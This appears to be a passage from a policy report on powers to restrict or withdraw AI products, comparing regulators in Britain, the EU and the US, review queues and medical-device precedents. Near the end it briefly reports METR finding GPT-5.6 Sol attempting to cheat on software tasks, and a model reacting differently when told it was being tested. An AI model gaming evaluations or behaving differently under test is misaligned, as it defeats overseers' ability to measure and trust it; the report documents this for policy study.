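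In a dispute, the same procedure can affect companies unequally. A large developer can assign twenty lawyers and engineers to its 21-day reply, while the start-up with the biology model may have only six employees. If only outside advisers can read the full file, a company that cannot afford them will see much less of the evidence. A regulator could reduce these disadvantages by giving small companies longer to reply or paying for an independent expert.

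The language requirement has a similar effect on foreign companies. Developers must reply to the Commission in an official EU language and translate any evidence in other languages. English is an official language, so an American developer can submit its internal records as they are, while a Chinese developer has to translate its records within the same 21 days, although it can ask for an extension.

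Authorities should also treat developers equally when choosing which products to act against. If Anthropic was right about the demonstration behind the June order, it alone lost customers over a weakness that was not unique to its newest models. An authority that finds a fault in one model should test close competitors for it soon afterwards. It may still have a reason to act against one product first, for example because that product has many more users.

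### Compensation when the regulator is wrong

British product-safety law is more generous to those affected by mistaken orders than the EU's AI rules are. Under section 14 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, an authority that reasonably suspects goods of breaking safety rules can issue a notice suspending their supply for up to six months. The supplier can appeal to a magistrates' court, or to a sheriff in Scotland. If the goods did not break the rules, the authority must compensate anyone with an interest in them for losses caused by the notice, unless that person's own neglect or default led to it. The supplier does not have to prove that the authority acted unreasonably.

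The Commission's rules for model developers include no such right. A developer could sue the EU for damages, but it would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it. This is difficult even after a court has annulled the decision. In 2001 the Commission blocked a merger between two electrical equipment companies, Schneider Electric and Legrand. A court annulled the decision the following year, partly because the Commission had not told Schneider clearly enough in advance about one of its objections. Schneider sought more than €1.6 billion, but in 2009 the Court of Justice allowed it to recover only the cost of taking part in the Commission's second examination of the merger.

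The British rule makes an authority check its evidence before it acts, and a small vendor might need the prospect of compensation to survive six months without sales. But the Act was written for physical goods and probably does not cover software that runs on a vendor's servers. The rule would also be hard to apply to a frontier model. A developer that earns $10 billion a year from one model would lose about $820 million in a 30-day suspension. An authority with a budget like AISI's £80 million a year could hardly risk having to pay that much, so it might leave a dangerous model on sale.

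A cap on compensation would reduce this problem. It could cover most of a small vendor's losses but only a small part of a large developer's, which is defensible because the large developer can more easily absorb a temporary loss. Central government could also pay the compensation, so that a single mistake would not use up the money for the next year's tests.

### Products that passed an earlier test

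Passing the test does not entitle a vendor to sell a product for ever. Suppose the hiring product passed when the permitted difference between age groups was two percentage points, and a later test finds a five-point difference among nurses. The vendor has no strong complaint if the authority makes it correct the product, because the standard has not changed and the first test missed the fault.

The vendor has a much stronger complaint if the authority lowers the limit to one point without having learned anything new. The product is as fair as it was when it passed, and the vendor has signed contracts relying on that result. A reasonable rule would apply the new limit to new products immediately and give existing ones about a year to comply. The EU's exemption for systems on sale before December 2027 is more generous, because it lasts until the developer significantly changes the design.

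Danger can also increase while the product and the standard stay the same. Someone may publish a reliable way round a model's safeguards, or connect the model to tools that its developer never tested. The European Commission can reopen a case if a model's systemic risk changes significantly. CCIA Europe wanted to limit reopening to significant new evidence relevant to the original case. This would give developers more certainty, but it might exclude a danger that arose after the case closed.

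EU law is clear about who pays only where a company has broken the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets member states allow their authorities to reclaim the full cost of dealing with a non-compliant product, including tests. The AI Office has a similar right to reclaim costs for the systems it supervises, including staff costs.

If a compliant product has to change because the standard did, the developer should normally pay for the update, because it will earn the revenue from future sales. The public should pay for the authority's own tests. Otherwise the authority could revise its standards as often as it liked at other people's expense. A transition period also reduces the developer's costs by letting the developer combine the change with an update it was already planning.

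### Businesses and users that lose a service

An order against a model can do more damage to companies that build on the model than to its developer. If the Commission withdraws the model inside the hiring product, the vendor has to find another model, rewrite its instructions and repeat its bias tests. The change may also require a new conformity assessment. The hiring product could therefore remain unavailable for weeks after the Commission allows the original model back on the market.

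The vendor has no right to a hearing in such a case, because the order is addressed to the model's developer. The vendor can complain to the AI Office about that developer, and the Commission must then ask for the vendor's views before closing any resulting proceedings. The adopted rules give the vendor no equivalent right before a withdrawal. Yet the vendor and its customers may know best how long a replacement would take and whether a partial restriction would be enough.

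Uuk warned that a developer might retaliate against a complainant by raising the price, degrading the service or ending the contract, and recommended keeping the complainant's identity confidential by default. The adopted rules protect business secrets and "other confidential information" but do not expressly include the complainant's name.

A sudden withdrawal is dangerous for some users. A hospital might use an AI system to decide which brain scans a doctor should read first. If the system misses 1% of urgent cases, the authority may want to stop it, but the hospital may miss more of them if it suddenly has to go back to reading scans in order of arrival. Under American rules on medical devices, the FDA cannot order a device recalled from hospitals if it decides that removing the device would endanger health more than leaving it in use.

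An authority could apply the same principle to AI by letting essential users keep using a withdrawn system for a fixed time, under closer supervision. The exception should depend on evidence that a sudden stop would cause harm, since almost every customer can claim to rely on a product. Users that prepare will need much less time, such as an employer that keeps a written manual procedure or a vendor that has already tested a second model.

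### People at risk while a hearing runs

Article 18 gives the company a hearing, but the people its product may be harming have no right to take part. Suppose the hiring product unfairly ranks 300 older nurses each working day. If the authority waits ten working days to hear the vendor, 3,000 more nurses will be affected, and most will never know. Some may be able to claim damages, but a payment two years later would do little to make up for missing out on a job.

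The authority can protect the nurses without abandoning the hearing. It could have the vendor turn off rankings for nursing jobs during those ten days and leave the rest of the product running. It could also require the vendor to keep every application and ranking, so that employers can reconsider the nurses if the suspicion proves correct. The AI Office can already order companies under its supervision to retain data.

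Uuk proposed letting civil society groups, independent researchers and affected businesses submit evidence during proceedings against model developers, as outsiders can in competition cases. A nurses' union, for instance, might have noticed the pattern before the vendor did. The adopted rules have no formal procedure for this. They also do not require the Commission to publish its evaluation results, so people may not learn that a model they were exposed to failed.

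### An invented example of proportionality

EU law expects authorities to act proportionately, which broadly means choosing the least restrictive measure that will achieve the aim. Some invented figures show how much that choice can depend on an estimate. Suppose an AI product has a 2% chance over the next year of causing £500 million of harm. The expected harm is:

0.02 × £500 million = £10 million

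Withdrawing the product would cost its developer and users £4 million and avoid all £10 million of expected harm, for a net gain of £6 million. Restricting it would cost £1 million and avoid 80% of the expected harm, or £8 million. Restriction is the better choice because its net gain is £7 million.

Now suppose a new test doubles the estimated probability to 4%.

| Measure | Cost | Net gain at 2% | Net gain at 4% |
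|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | £4 million | £10m − £4m = **£6m** | £20m − £4m = **£16m** |
| Restriction | £1 million | £8m − £1m = **£7m** | £16m − £1m = **£15m** |

Withdrawal is now better. It costs £3 million more than restriction but removes the last 20% of the risk, so it is worth the extra cost once 20% of the expected harm exceeds £3 million. The expected harm must therefore pass £15 million, which it does at a probability of 3%.

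A test can rarely distinguish a 2% chance of disaster from a 4% chance, so two careful regulators could look at the same evidence and choose different measures. This is a strong reason to let the developer see and challenge the estimate. The choice also depends on how much risk the restriction removes. If it removed only 70%, the two measures would be equally good at a 2% chance of disaster.

The calculation also gives every pound equal weight, whoever loses it. A wealthy developer might lose the £4 million, or hospitals might, and the people harmed might never have chosen to use the product. An authority could reasonably accept a lower net gain to protect people from death or serious injury.

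The same figures can help decide what to do during a 21-day hearing, if the risk and costs are spread evenly over the year. Leaving the product alone would allow about £575,000 of expected harm. Withdrawing it would cost about £230,000. A restriction would cost about £58,000 and leave about £115,000 of expected harm, a total of £173,000, so it would again be the best choice at 2%. But withdrawal costs are seldom spread evenly. If customers left in the first week and never returned, a withdrawal would cost close to the full £4 million even if the developer won the hearing.

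## Which regulator would hold the powers

Whoever holds these powers must estimate how dangerous a product is, choose between restricting and withdrawing it, and defend the choice in court. In Britain no public body has this job for AI as a whole. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI but none is dedicated to it. Reformers could strengthen the existing regulators, create a new one, give AISI legal powers or license private auditors.

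### Existing regulators with more powers

British ministers prefer to use existing regulators. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer of 28 April, Narayan (2026) wrote that nearly all AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". The argument is that a health regulator, for example, knows how hospitals work and the harm a missed diagnosis can do, so it can judge a system together with the doctors who use it. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, also opposes a single AI regulator. He wants existing bodies to apply common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

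Three of these bodies described their powers to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law against employers and service providers, and can examine the data behind a system that seems to discriminate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates companies' use of personal data, from training a model to running a phone app. Under a recent law, it will be able to compel witnesses and make a company pay for an outside technical report. Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises the use of AI by the companies it regulates, but has no power over the underlying models.

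None of these regulators can approve or refuse an AI product in advance. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said so directly. William Malcolm of the ICO said that companies must consult his office about some high-risk uses of data, but that it has "no veto as such". Andrew Breeze of Ofcom did not answer the question, but Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom also lacks the power, which fits his account of its remit. If the hiring product went on sale in Britain, the EHRC could investigate the rankings and the ICO could demand a report on how they work, but neither could have delayed the launch.

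The main objection to this design is that it leaves some products in gaps between regulators. Breeze could not immediately name anything that was wholly unregulated, but he said that some chatbots and image generators do not fit squarely within online safety law. Stephenson thought social security was poorly covered. She said the tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, and that in 63% of those cases they had not left permanently. Responsibility for AI is also divided among ministers. Computer Weekly reported that Narayan told the same committee he was "definitely not responsible for public service deployment of AI", which is another minister's responsibility.

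### One new AI regulator

In its September report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and asked for a new regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar proposal in July. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute wants a regulator that can compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. Such a body could deal with a faulty model once, at its source, whereas thirteen sector regulators would each have to pursue the companies in their field that had built something on it.

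Spain created a dedicated agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, in 2023, but EU law normally leaves AI at banks to financial supervisors and gives data protection authorities a large role in overseeing police systems. A new regulator seldom oversees all uses of AI, and each division of responsibility with an older regulator could cause delay.

Stephenson objected that AI "is not one thing". A single regulator would need to understand recruitment, medicine, policing and cyberattack, and would repeat work that others already do. She wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first. Breeze could accept a coordinating body if it delegated questions within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom. Both witnesses had an interest in keeping their own responsibilities, but duplication is a real risk.

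A narrower regulator would avoid much of this duplication. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a flexible regulator for only the most advanced AI development, a task no British regulator has now. Breeze described the choice as treating AI like electricity, which governments mostly regulate through its uses, or like medicines. Both comparisons can be right, because the danger of the hiring product comes from its use, while a model that can hack into power stations is dangerous whatever its developer sells it for. Britain could therefore leave products like the first to the EHRC and have a new body regulate models like the second.

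### AISI as a tester or a regulator

Making AISI the regulator would be the quickest way to combine technical skill with legal power. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes AISI's work as "disconnected from regulatory action", so AISI can find a danger that no one has a duty to deal with.

In the early 1900s the Bureau of Chemistry, a laboratory in the US Department of Agriculture, tested food preservatives on volunteers. Congress gave it a central role in enforcing the food and drug law of 1906. Combining research and enforcement helped the new law start quickly, but in 1927 the government moved the research elsewhere, and the enforcement side became today's FDA.

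British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee are cautious about doing the same with AISI. The committee observes that the institute "is not a regulator" and wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent on which its work has depended. A developer's engineers may speak freely to a researcher who is trying to understand a model, but its lawyers would want to check every answer if that researcher could help to fine the company. Scientists who joined AISI to study models might also leave if they had to spend months preparing court cases.

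The committee's other reason is that the government should decide which risks society accepts. AISI can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but that does not qualify it to decide how much extra danger the public should bear. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* likewise recommends an independent, technical AISI that does not regulate. AISI would develop test methods, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers.

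European medicines law also separates the tester from the decision-maker. Scientists at the European Medicines Agency assess a new medicine, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise it. Under such a split, however, officials who did not run the tests may misunderstand them or take weeks to act, so a regulator that relies on AISI would still need its own experts.

Separating AISI from the regulator would also protect developers' cooperation less than it first appears. If AISI had to pass alarming results to the regulator, a developer would have almost as much reason to be guarded as if AISI were the regulator, but if AISI could withhold them, the regulator might never hear of the danger. A legal right of access would reduce the problem by letting AISI test a model even if the developer was reluctant, although AISI would still need goodwill to get the best help from the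 developer's engineers.

An independent tester must also be accountable to someone. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), now the Business Committee, complained to AISI's director that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting.

### Private auditors under public supervision

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would do much of the inspecting, and the government would supervise them. A small public office can watch ten auditors more easily than it can test every model. Private auditors can also pay market salaries and expand when demand rises, but their income comes from the companies they judge.

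Financial auditing has the same conflict. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Some of the board's staff later leaked its confidential inspection plans to one of those firms, KPMG, which used them to revise its audit files before the inspectors came. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A supervisor of AI auditors should therefore choose its checks at random and repeat some of the tests itself, so it too would need technical staff.

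### National authorities and the EU's AI Office

The EU combines several of these designs. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, also makes the office "exclusively competent" to supervise systems built by the same company or group as their underlying model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

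National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even when one company built every part of them: AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure or the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. They also supervise most deployers.

The hiring product's vendor licenses its model from another company, so a national authority will supervise the vendor. If a frontier developer sold a similar product built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer, but a national authority would still supervise each employer that used it. If older applicants in Madrid then fared badly, the Spanish authority could examine how an employer had set up the software, but would have to ask the AI Office to act against the developer. An equality body investigating a complaint about this would get the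 technical documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the developer if necessary.

The amendment does give the Commission a role before sale. Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for assessing the high-risk systems in its remit that need an outside assessor. The Commission must entrust these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can immediately take an assessment away from a body that performs badly. The developer applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly. This arrangement should make it harder for a developer to look for a lenient assessor.

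The role is small, however, and mainly covers biometric systems. Hiring software and most other listed uses need no outside assessment, and national authorities still oversee most AI in regulated products. The Commission also gained no power to approve a frontier model before release.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the AI Office's new powers start on 2 August 2026, before the high-risk duties they will help to enforce. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If an inspection needs a warrant, a national judge can refuse it if it would be arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the investigation is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the office's decision is lawful.

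According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the AI Act, references to the AI Office mean the European Commission, so the office is not independent of it. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements and promotes European AI companies. An American developer could reasonably fear that a trade dispute would affect its case, and a European user could fear that the dispute would make the Commission more lenient towards the developer. The office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, so outsiders can at least compare how it treats different companies.

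### Three American agencies

The federal bills would give emergency powers to the Commerce Department or Homeland Security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, already has some authority over AI products on sale.

| Agency | Authority now | Expertise | Independence from the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Controls exports; its testing centre, CAISI, evaluates models by agreement | Strong on frontier models and trade | Low; the president can dismiss the secretary at will |
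| Homeland Security | Can order civilian federal agencies to secure or disconnect systems; mostly advises private companies | Strong on cyberattacks and infrastructure | Low; the president can dismiss the secretary at will |
| Federal Trade Commission | Can investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive practices; cannot require approval before sale | Strong on consumer harm and privacy | Higher by design; commissioners serve fixed terms |

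Commerce has the strongest claim to decide whether a new model is dangerous because it houses CAISI. But the department also promotes American exports, so it would sometimes have to restrict a product it was helping to sell. Its current power to stop a model is a by-product of trade law, which is a poor basis for protecting Americans from a model used at home.

Homeland Security's cyber agency can act quickly within the government. In December 2020, it told federal agencies to disconnect SolarWinds network software immediately because hackers had hidden malicious code in it. The agency had no similar power over private companies that used the software. A month earlier, Trump had dismissed its director, Christopher Krebs, who had contradicted his claims of election fraud. A director who can lose the job for an unwelcome finding may hesitate to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous.

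The FTC is better suited to products such as the hiring software, at least where a vendor makes false claims about fairness. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces discrimination law against private employers. In 2023 the FTC reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Such orders are effective, but this one came years after the harm.

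By law, a president may dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners without citing any of these grounds, and that September the Supreme Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while it considered her case. Fixed terms alone may therefore not protect a regulator with the power to block AI models.

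The intelligence agencies could also hold the powers, since they know most about foreign attackers. Hatheway objected to relying on them because a national security review would ignore subjects such as privacy and the reliability of information. The agencies would also find it hard to publish their reasons.

### Budgets, staff and computing power

Stephenson told the committee that the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to perform its legal duties. She said this amounted to a 35% loss in real terms. The budget is about a fifth of AISI's. The EHRC expected a small increase in the coming year, but it had also taken on new work, including gender pay gap reporting. The government had promised to discuss future capacity with regulators before its spending review, but Stephenson said it had not done so with the EHRC.

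Ofcom is better equipped, with around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. But it regulates an estimated 150,000 online services, or about 2,500 for each AI specialist. Malcolm said the ICO could always do more with more money but works within its means.

The difference arises partly because companies fund Ofcom and most of the ICO's data protection work through compulsory fees, while the EHRC depends on a government grant. In 2024 the Commons science committee suggested a one-off or recurring levy on industry to support regulators' work on AI, according to Tech Monitor. If companies sold £20 billion of AI services a year in Britain, a 0.1% levy on those sales would raise £20 million, more than the EHRC's budget. Parliament would have to set the rate in law, because a regulator that negotiated its income with developers would be reluctant to offend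 them.

The EU's amendment requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office and calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical knowledge, but it gives no figures and leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, some of whom work on research funding and industrial policy. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, a small fraction of AISI's present budget.

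A public tester is constrained by staffing and computing power as well as money. AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for the civil service but far below what a leading developer pays. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Testing a model takes much less computing power than training one, but long tests of agents can still be expensive. A public tester could borrow the developer's machines, but that would let the developer see what it is testing.

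### Capture by industry

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. A small office that depends on developers for access, computing power and future jobs may gradually come to see risk as they do. Hatheway reports that even METR, an independent nonprofit evaluator, receives computing credits from laboratories it works with.

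Barring staff from joining a developer for two years after they leave the regulator would reduce one of these pressures, but it would also deter the specialists whom the regulator finds hardest to recruit. Paying former staff during the ban would make it less of a deterrent. Publishing test results would also help, because outside researchers could then notice if the regulator had been too lenient.

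Ministers can also bring industry's views into a regulator. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted the Competition and Markets Authority to do more for economic growth, replaced its chair. The interim chair, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. His experience may have been useful, but the change showed other regulators that ministers can replace the leaders of a regulator they consider too strict.

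### Political misuse of a power to block

A government could use the same power to punish a developer that had criticised it, help a rival company or influence what a chatbot tells voters. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. That order covers only government purchases, but if a president could block sales to everyone on similar grounds, every developer would have a strong reason to adjust its model's answers to suit the party in power.

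A power that covers only measurable physical dangers, such as help with biological weapons, is harder to misuse than one that covers "harmful" content. But a narrow power would not cover unfair hiring. Where the law has to use broader terms, the regulator's independence matters more.

Complete independence would conflict with the Business Committee's wish for elected politicians to decide which risks are acceptable. Ministers could satisfy both aims by setting the limits publicly and in advance, and leaving a regulator they cannot easily dismiss to apply them to each product. A minister could then change the limits for every developer, but could not quietly exempt one company or single another out.

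### When two regulators disagree

Regulators can reach opposite conclusions because the law gives them different aims. Malcolm pointed out that the less personal data a company uses, the more bias it may create. The ICO has to make companies limit their use of this data, while the EHRC needs them to know enough about applicants to detect discrimination. The hiring product's vendor could delete applicants' ages to satisfy the ICO and then be unable to prove to the EHRC that the product is fair.

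Cooperation can settle many of these conflicts in advance. Ofcom and the ICO work together on age checks, which protect children but require more personal data. They also belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum with the competition and financial regulators. The EHRC is not a member, and Breeze said a larger group is harder to coordinate. According to Computer Weekly, Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, called for better information-sharing and compulsory audits so that large companies could not go "forum shopping or running one regulator against another".

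Emergencies need a firmer rule about who can stop a product. Suppose three regulators judged independently, any one of them could stop a product, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Requiring all three to agree would almost eliminate that mistake, but if each had a 90% chance of recognising a real danger, all three would recognise it only about 73% of the time.

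A better rule would name one lead regulator for each kind of harm and let it order a short suspension on its own, after consulting the other regulators if there is time. A tribunal could settle any remaining dispute within days. The law also has to make clear which regulator is in charge, because a court may overturn an order from the wrong one. Italy's fine against OpenAI, for example, failed solely on jurisdictional grounds.

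The EU divides the work on a similar principle, though its process is slower. The AI Office must notify the authority in each affected national market before it restricts or withdraws a system, but it does not need that authority's consent. A national authority that thinks the office is doing too little can only send it a reasoned request.

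## Effects on product timelines

Any regulator with these powers would need time to use them, and AI developers release models often. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts the main text and reasoning models released by seven leading developers: eight in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. At the 2026 rate, a new model appears about every eight days, and each developer averages six or seven a year. Google was faster still in the autumn, when Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, became its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

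According to *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026), a frontier model stays in first place for an average of 41 days. If a review held up only one developer for 30 days, it would use up about three-quarters of that lead. But if every developer had to wait 30 days, each launch would come a month later and the order would stay the same. Developers could train their next models during the wait, so they would not have to release fewer models. Customers would get each improvement a month late, which could be serious for improvements that help them defend against cyberattacks. Delays that varied unpredictably between developers would harm competition much more than a uniform wait would.

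### How long evaluators have now

Outside evaluators usually get less than a month. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published durations up to April 2026, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. Some of them are:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
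| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Most evaluations have no published duration, so the reported ones may not be typical. In July 2026, some testers said they had far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop the experiments.

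The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that with more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, then debug and repeat them, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability. The developer has to assign staff to help them and may have to launch later. Twenty business days is four weeks, so a 30-day review would give evaluators little more than the code's minimum.

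A review can also end without a clear answer. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task, in hours of human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures, but more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. A regulator with the same results would have to extend the review or decide without a good measurement.

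The US government asked OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and the official review delayed the public launch by about 13 days. The limited release began on 26 June, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports. The Commerce Department approved the public launch after further tests, and OpenAI set it for 9 July, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. Officials may have started testing before the limited release.

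There are no comparable figures yet for conformity assessments under the EU's AI Act, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. The vendor of the hiring product will assess its own product, so it can largely control the timing. A company that needs a notified body to assess its product may wait much longer. In European Commission surveys, these bodies have often reported taking more than a year to certify a medical device.

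### A queue of reviews

Suppose six developers each release eight models a year, and a regulator reviews every model for 30 days. These figures are invented, but eight releases is not far above the 2026 average. The regulator would receive 48 models a year, and the average number under review at any time would be:

48 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.9

Four review teams could finish 48.7 reviews a year, just enough to keep up with new models. They would be busy 99% of the time and have almost no capacity to catch up after a busy month. If four models were waiting and new ones kept arriving at the usual rate, the queue would take six years to clear.

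| Review teams | Reviews they can finish in a year | Time spent busy | Time to clear a queue of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.7 | 99% | 6 years |
| 5 | 60.8 | 79% | Just under 4 months |
| 6 | 73.0 | 66% | About 2 months |

Such a queue could easily form, because developers often launch at the same time as their rivals. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them. Even if launches were spread randomly over the year, four teams would regularly fall behind. With six teams, standard queueing formulas suggest that about a quarter of models would have to wait for a team, and that the average wait across all models would be only two to four days. The queue would stay short because each team would be idle a third of the time, which a finance ministry might see as wasteful.

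The number of teams also has to grow with the number of models. If releases doubled to 96 a year, as they did between 2024 and 2025 in Segreto's count, six teams would fall behind by 23 reviews every year. Longer reviews also require more teams. At 90 days each, the limit in the abandoned draft of Trump's order, reviewing the 48 models would take about 12 teams.

Reviewing only major releases would reduce the regulator's work. If two of each developer's eight releases were major, the regulator would receive 12 models a year and have about one under review at a time. Two teams would be busy half the time. Four teams could spend 60 days on each model and still be busy only half the time, which would allow more thorough testing of the most important models.

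The law would then have to define a major release, and developers would have a reason to make their releases look minor. Version numbers don't reliably show how much a model has changed. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 sounds like a small update to Fable 5.1, but in peralice's experiment it reacted very differently to being told about a test. A regulator could instead run a two-day screening test on every model and fully review those that showed new abilities. Screening all 48 models would take one team 96 days a year.

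### Review times for medical devices

Medical devices are the best-measured comparison, because the FDA has reviewed them for decades and authorised more than 1,300 that use AI. Most go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A device without such a predecessor can use the De Novo pathway, which requires independent evidence that the device is safe and effective, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains. The strictest procedure, premarket approval, is for high-risk devices such as pacemakers.

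In the first half of 2026, a 510(k) clearance took about 156 days on average, and a premarket approval took about 599, up from about 402 a year earlier, according to MedTech Dive (2026). The 599-day average covers only 23 devices, and a few very slow reviews raised it. The FDA's draft targets for 2028 to 2032 are shorter than these averages, at 285 days for premarket approval and 128 days for 510(k) clearance, falling to 112. The draft targets resemble the current ones, according to MedTech Dive (2026).

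These times would be very hard to apply to frontier models. By Tunguz's average, the lead would change three times during a model's 156-day wait. The 48 models in the invented example would need about 21 teams. Even the FDA's targets are based on products that stay on sale for years and change only occasionally.

Reviewing changes to approved devices is a large part of the FDA's work. In 2025 the agency granted 41 premarket approvals and 2,210 supplements, most of them for such changes, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. An AI regulator that required approval for every update could likewise spend most of its time on existing products.

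### Updates under a change control plan

Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve some future changes to a medical device along with the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

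Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new types of scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and does not raise more false alarms. A version that meets both conditions can go to hospitals immediately. If the company wants the software to look for tumours too, it needs a new review, because the plan does not cover that use.

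A plan like this would suit the hiring product. Its vendor could promise to retrain it every three months and release the new version only if the difference between age groups stayed below two percentage points in every profession. The AI Act's rule on substantial modification already allows changes that the developer assessed in advance.

A frontier developer would find such a plan much harder to write, because it often trains a new model to do things the old one couldn't, and some of the new abilities may surprise it. A plan could cover a faster version of the same model or a better safety filter, but a test written for last year's abilities might miss a new way of attacking computer networks.

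### Whether lighter review leads to more recalls

If a shorter or easier review let through more faulty products, recalls should be more common afterwards, but two things complicate the comparison. The FDA's definition of a recall includes correcting a device in place, for example with a software update, so many recalled devices stay in use. Most recalls also involve 510(k) devices because there are so many of them. The FDA cleared 3,238 in 2025, about 79 for each new premarket approval.

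Dubin and colleagues (2021) followed devices that the FDA authorised from 2008 to 2017. Makers recalled roughly one in ten of those cleared through 510(k), but more than one in four of those with premarket approval, the stricter review used for riskier devices. A fault in a pacemaker is more dangerous than one in a thermometer, so makers and regulators have more reason to look for it and act on it. The higher recall rate therefore does not mean that strict review makes devices less safe.

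Two studies avoid part of this problem by looking only at devices that use AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Adjusted for company type, year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

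In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the time from authorisation to recall for 903 devices. Makers recalled 7.8% of the 218 devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of the 505 with one. The gap shrank when the researchers accounted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study (range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%), so the uncertainty is large.

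Ren and colleagues also compared devices by whether an accredited private reviewer could assess them in place of the FDA. Makers recalled 5.5% of the eligible devices and 4.1% of the others, but after adjustment the eligible ones appeared slightly safer. Neither result is strong evidence about private review, partly because many eligible devices may have gone to the FDA anyway.

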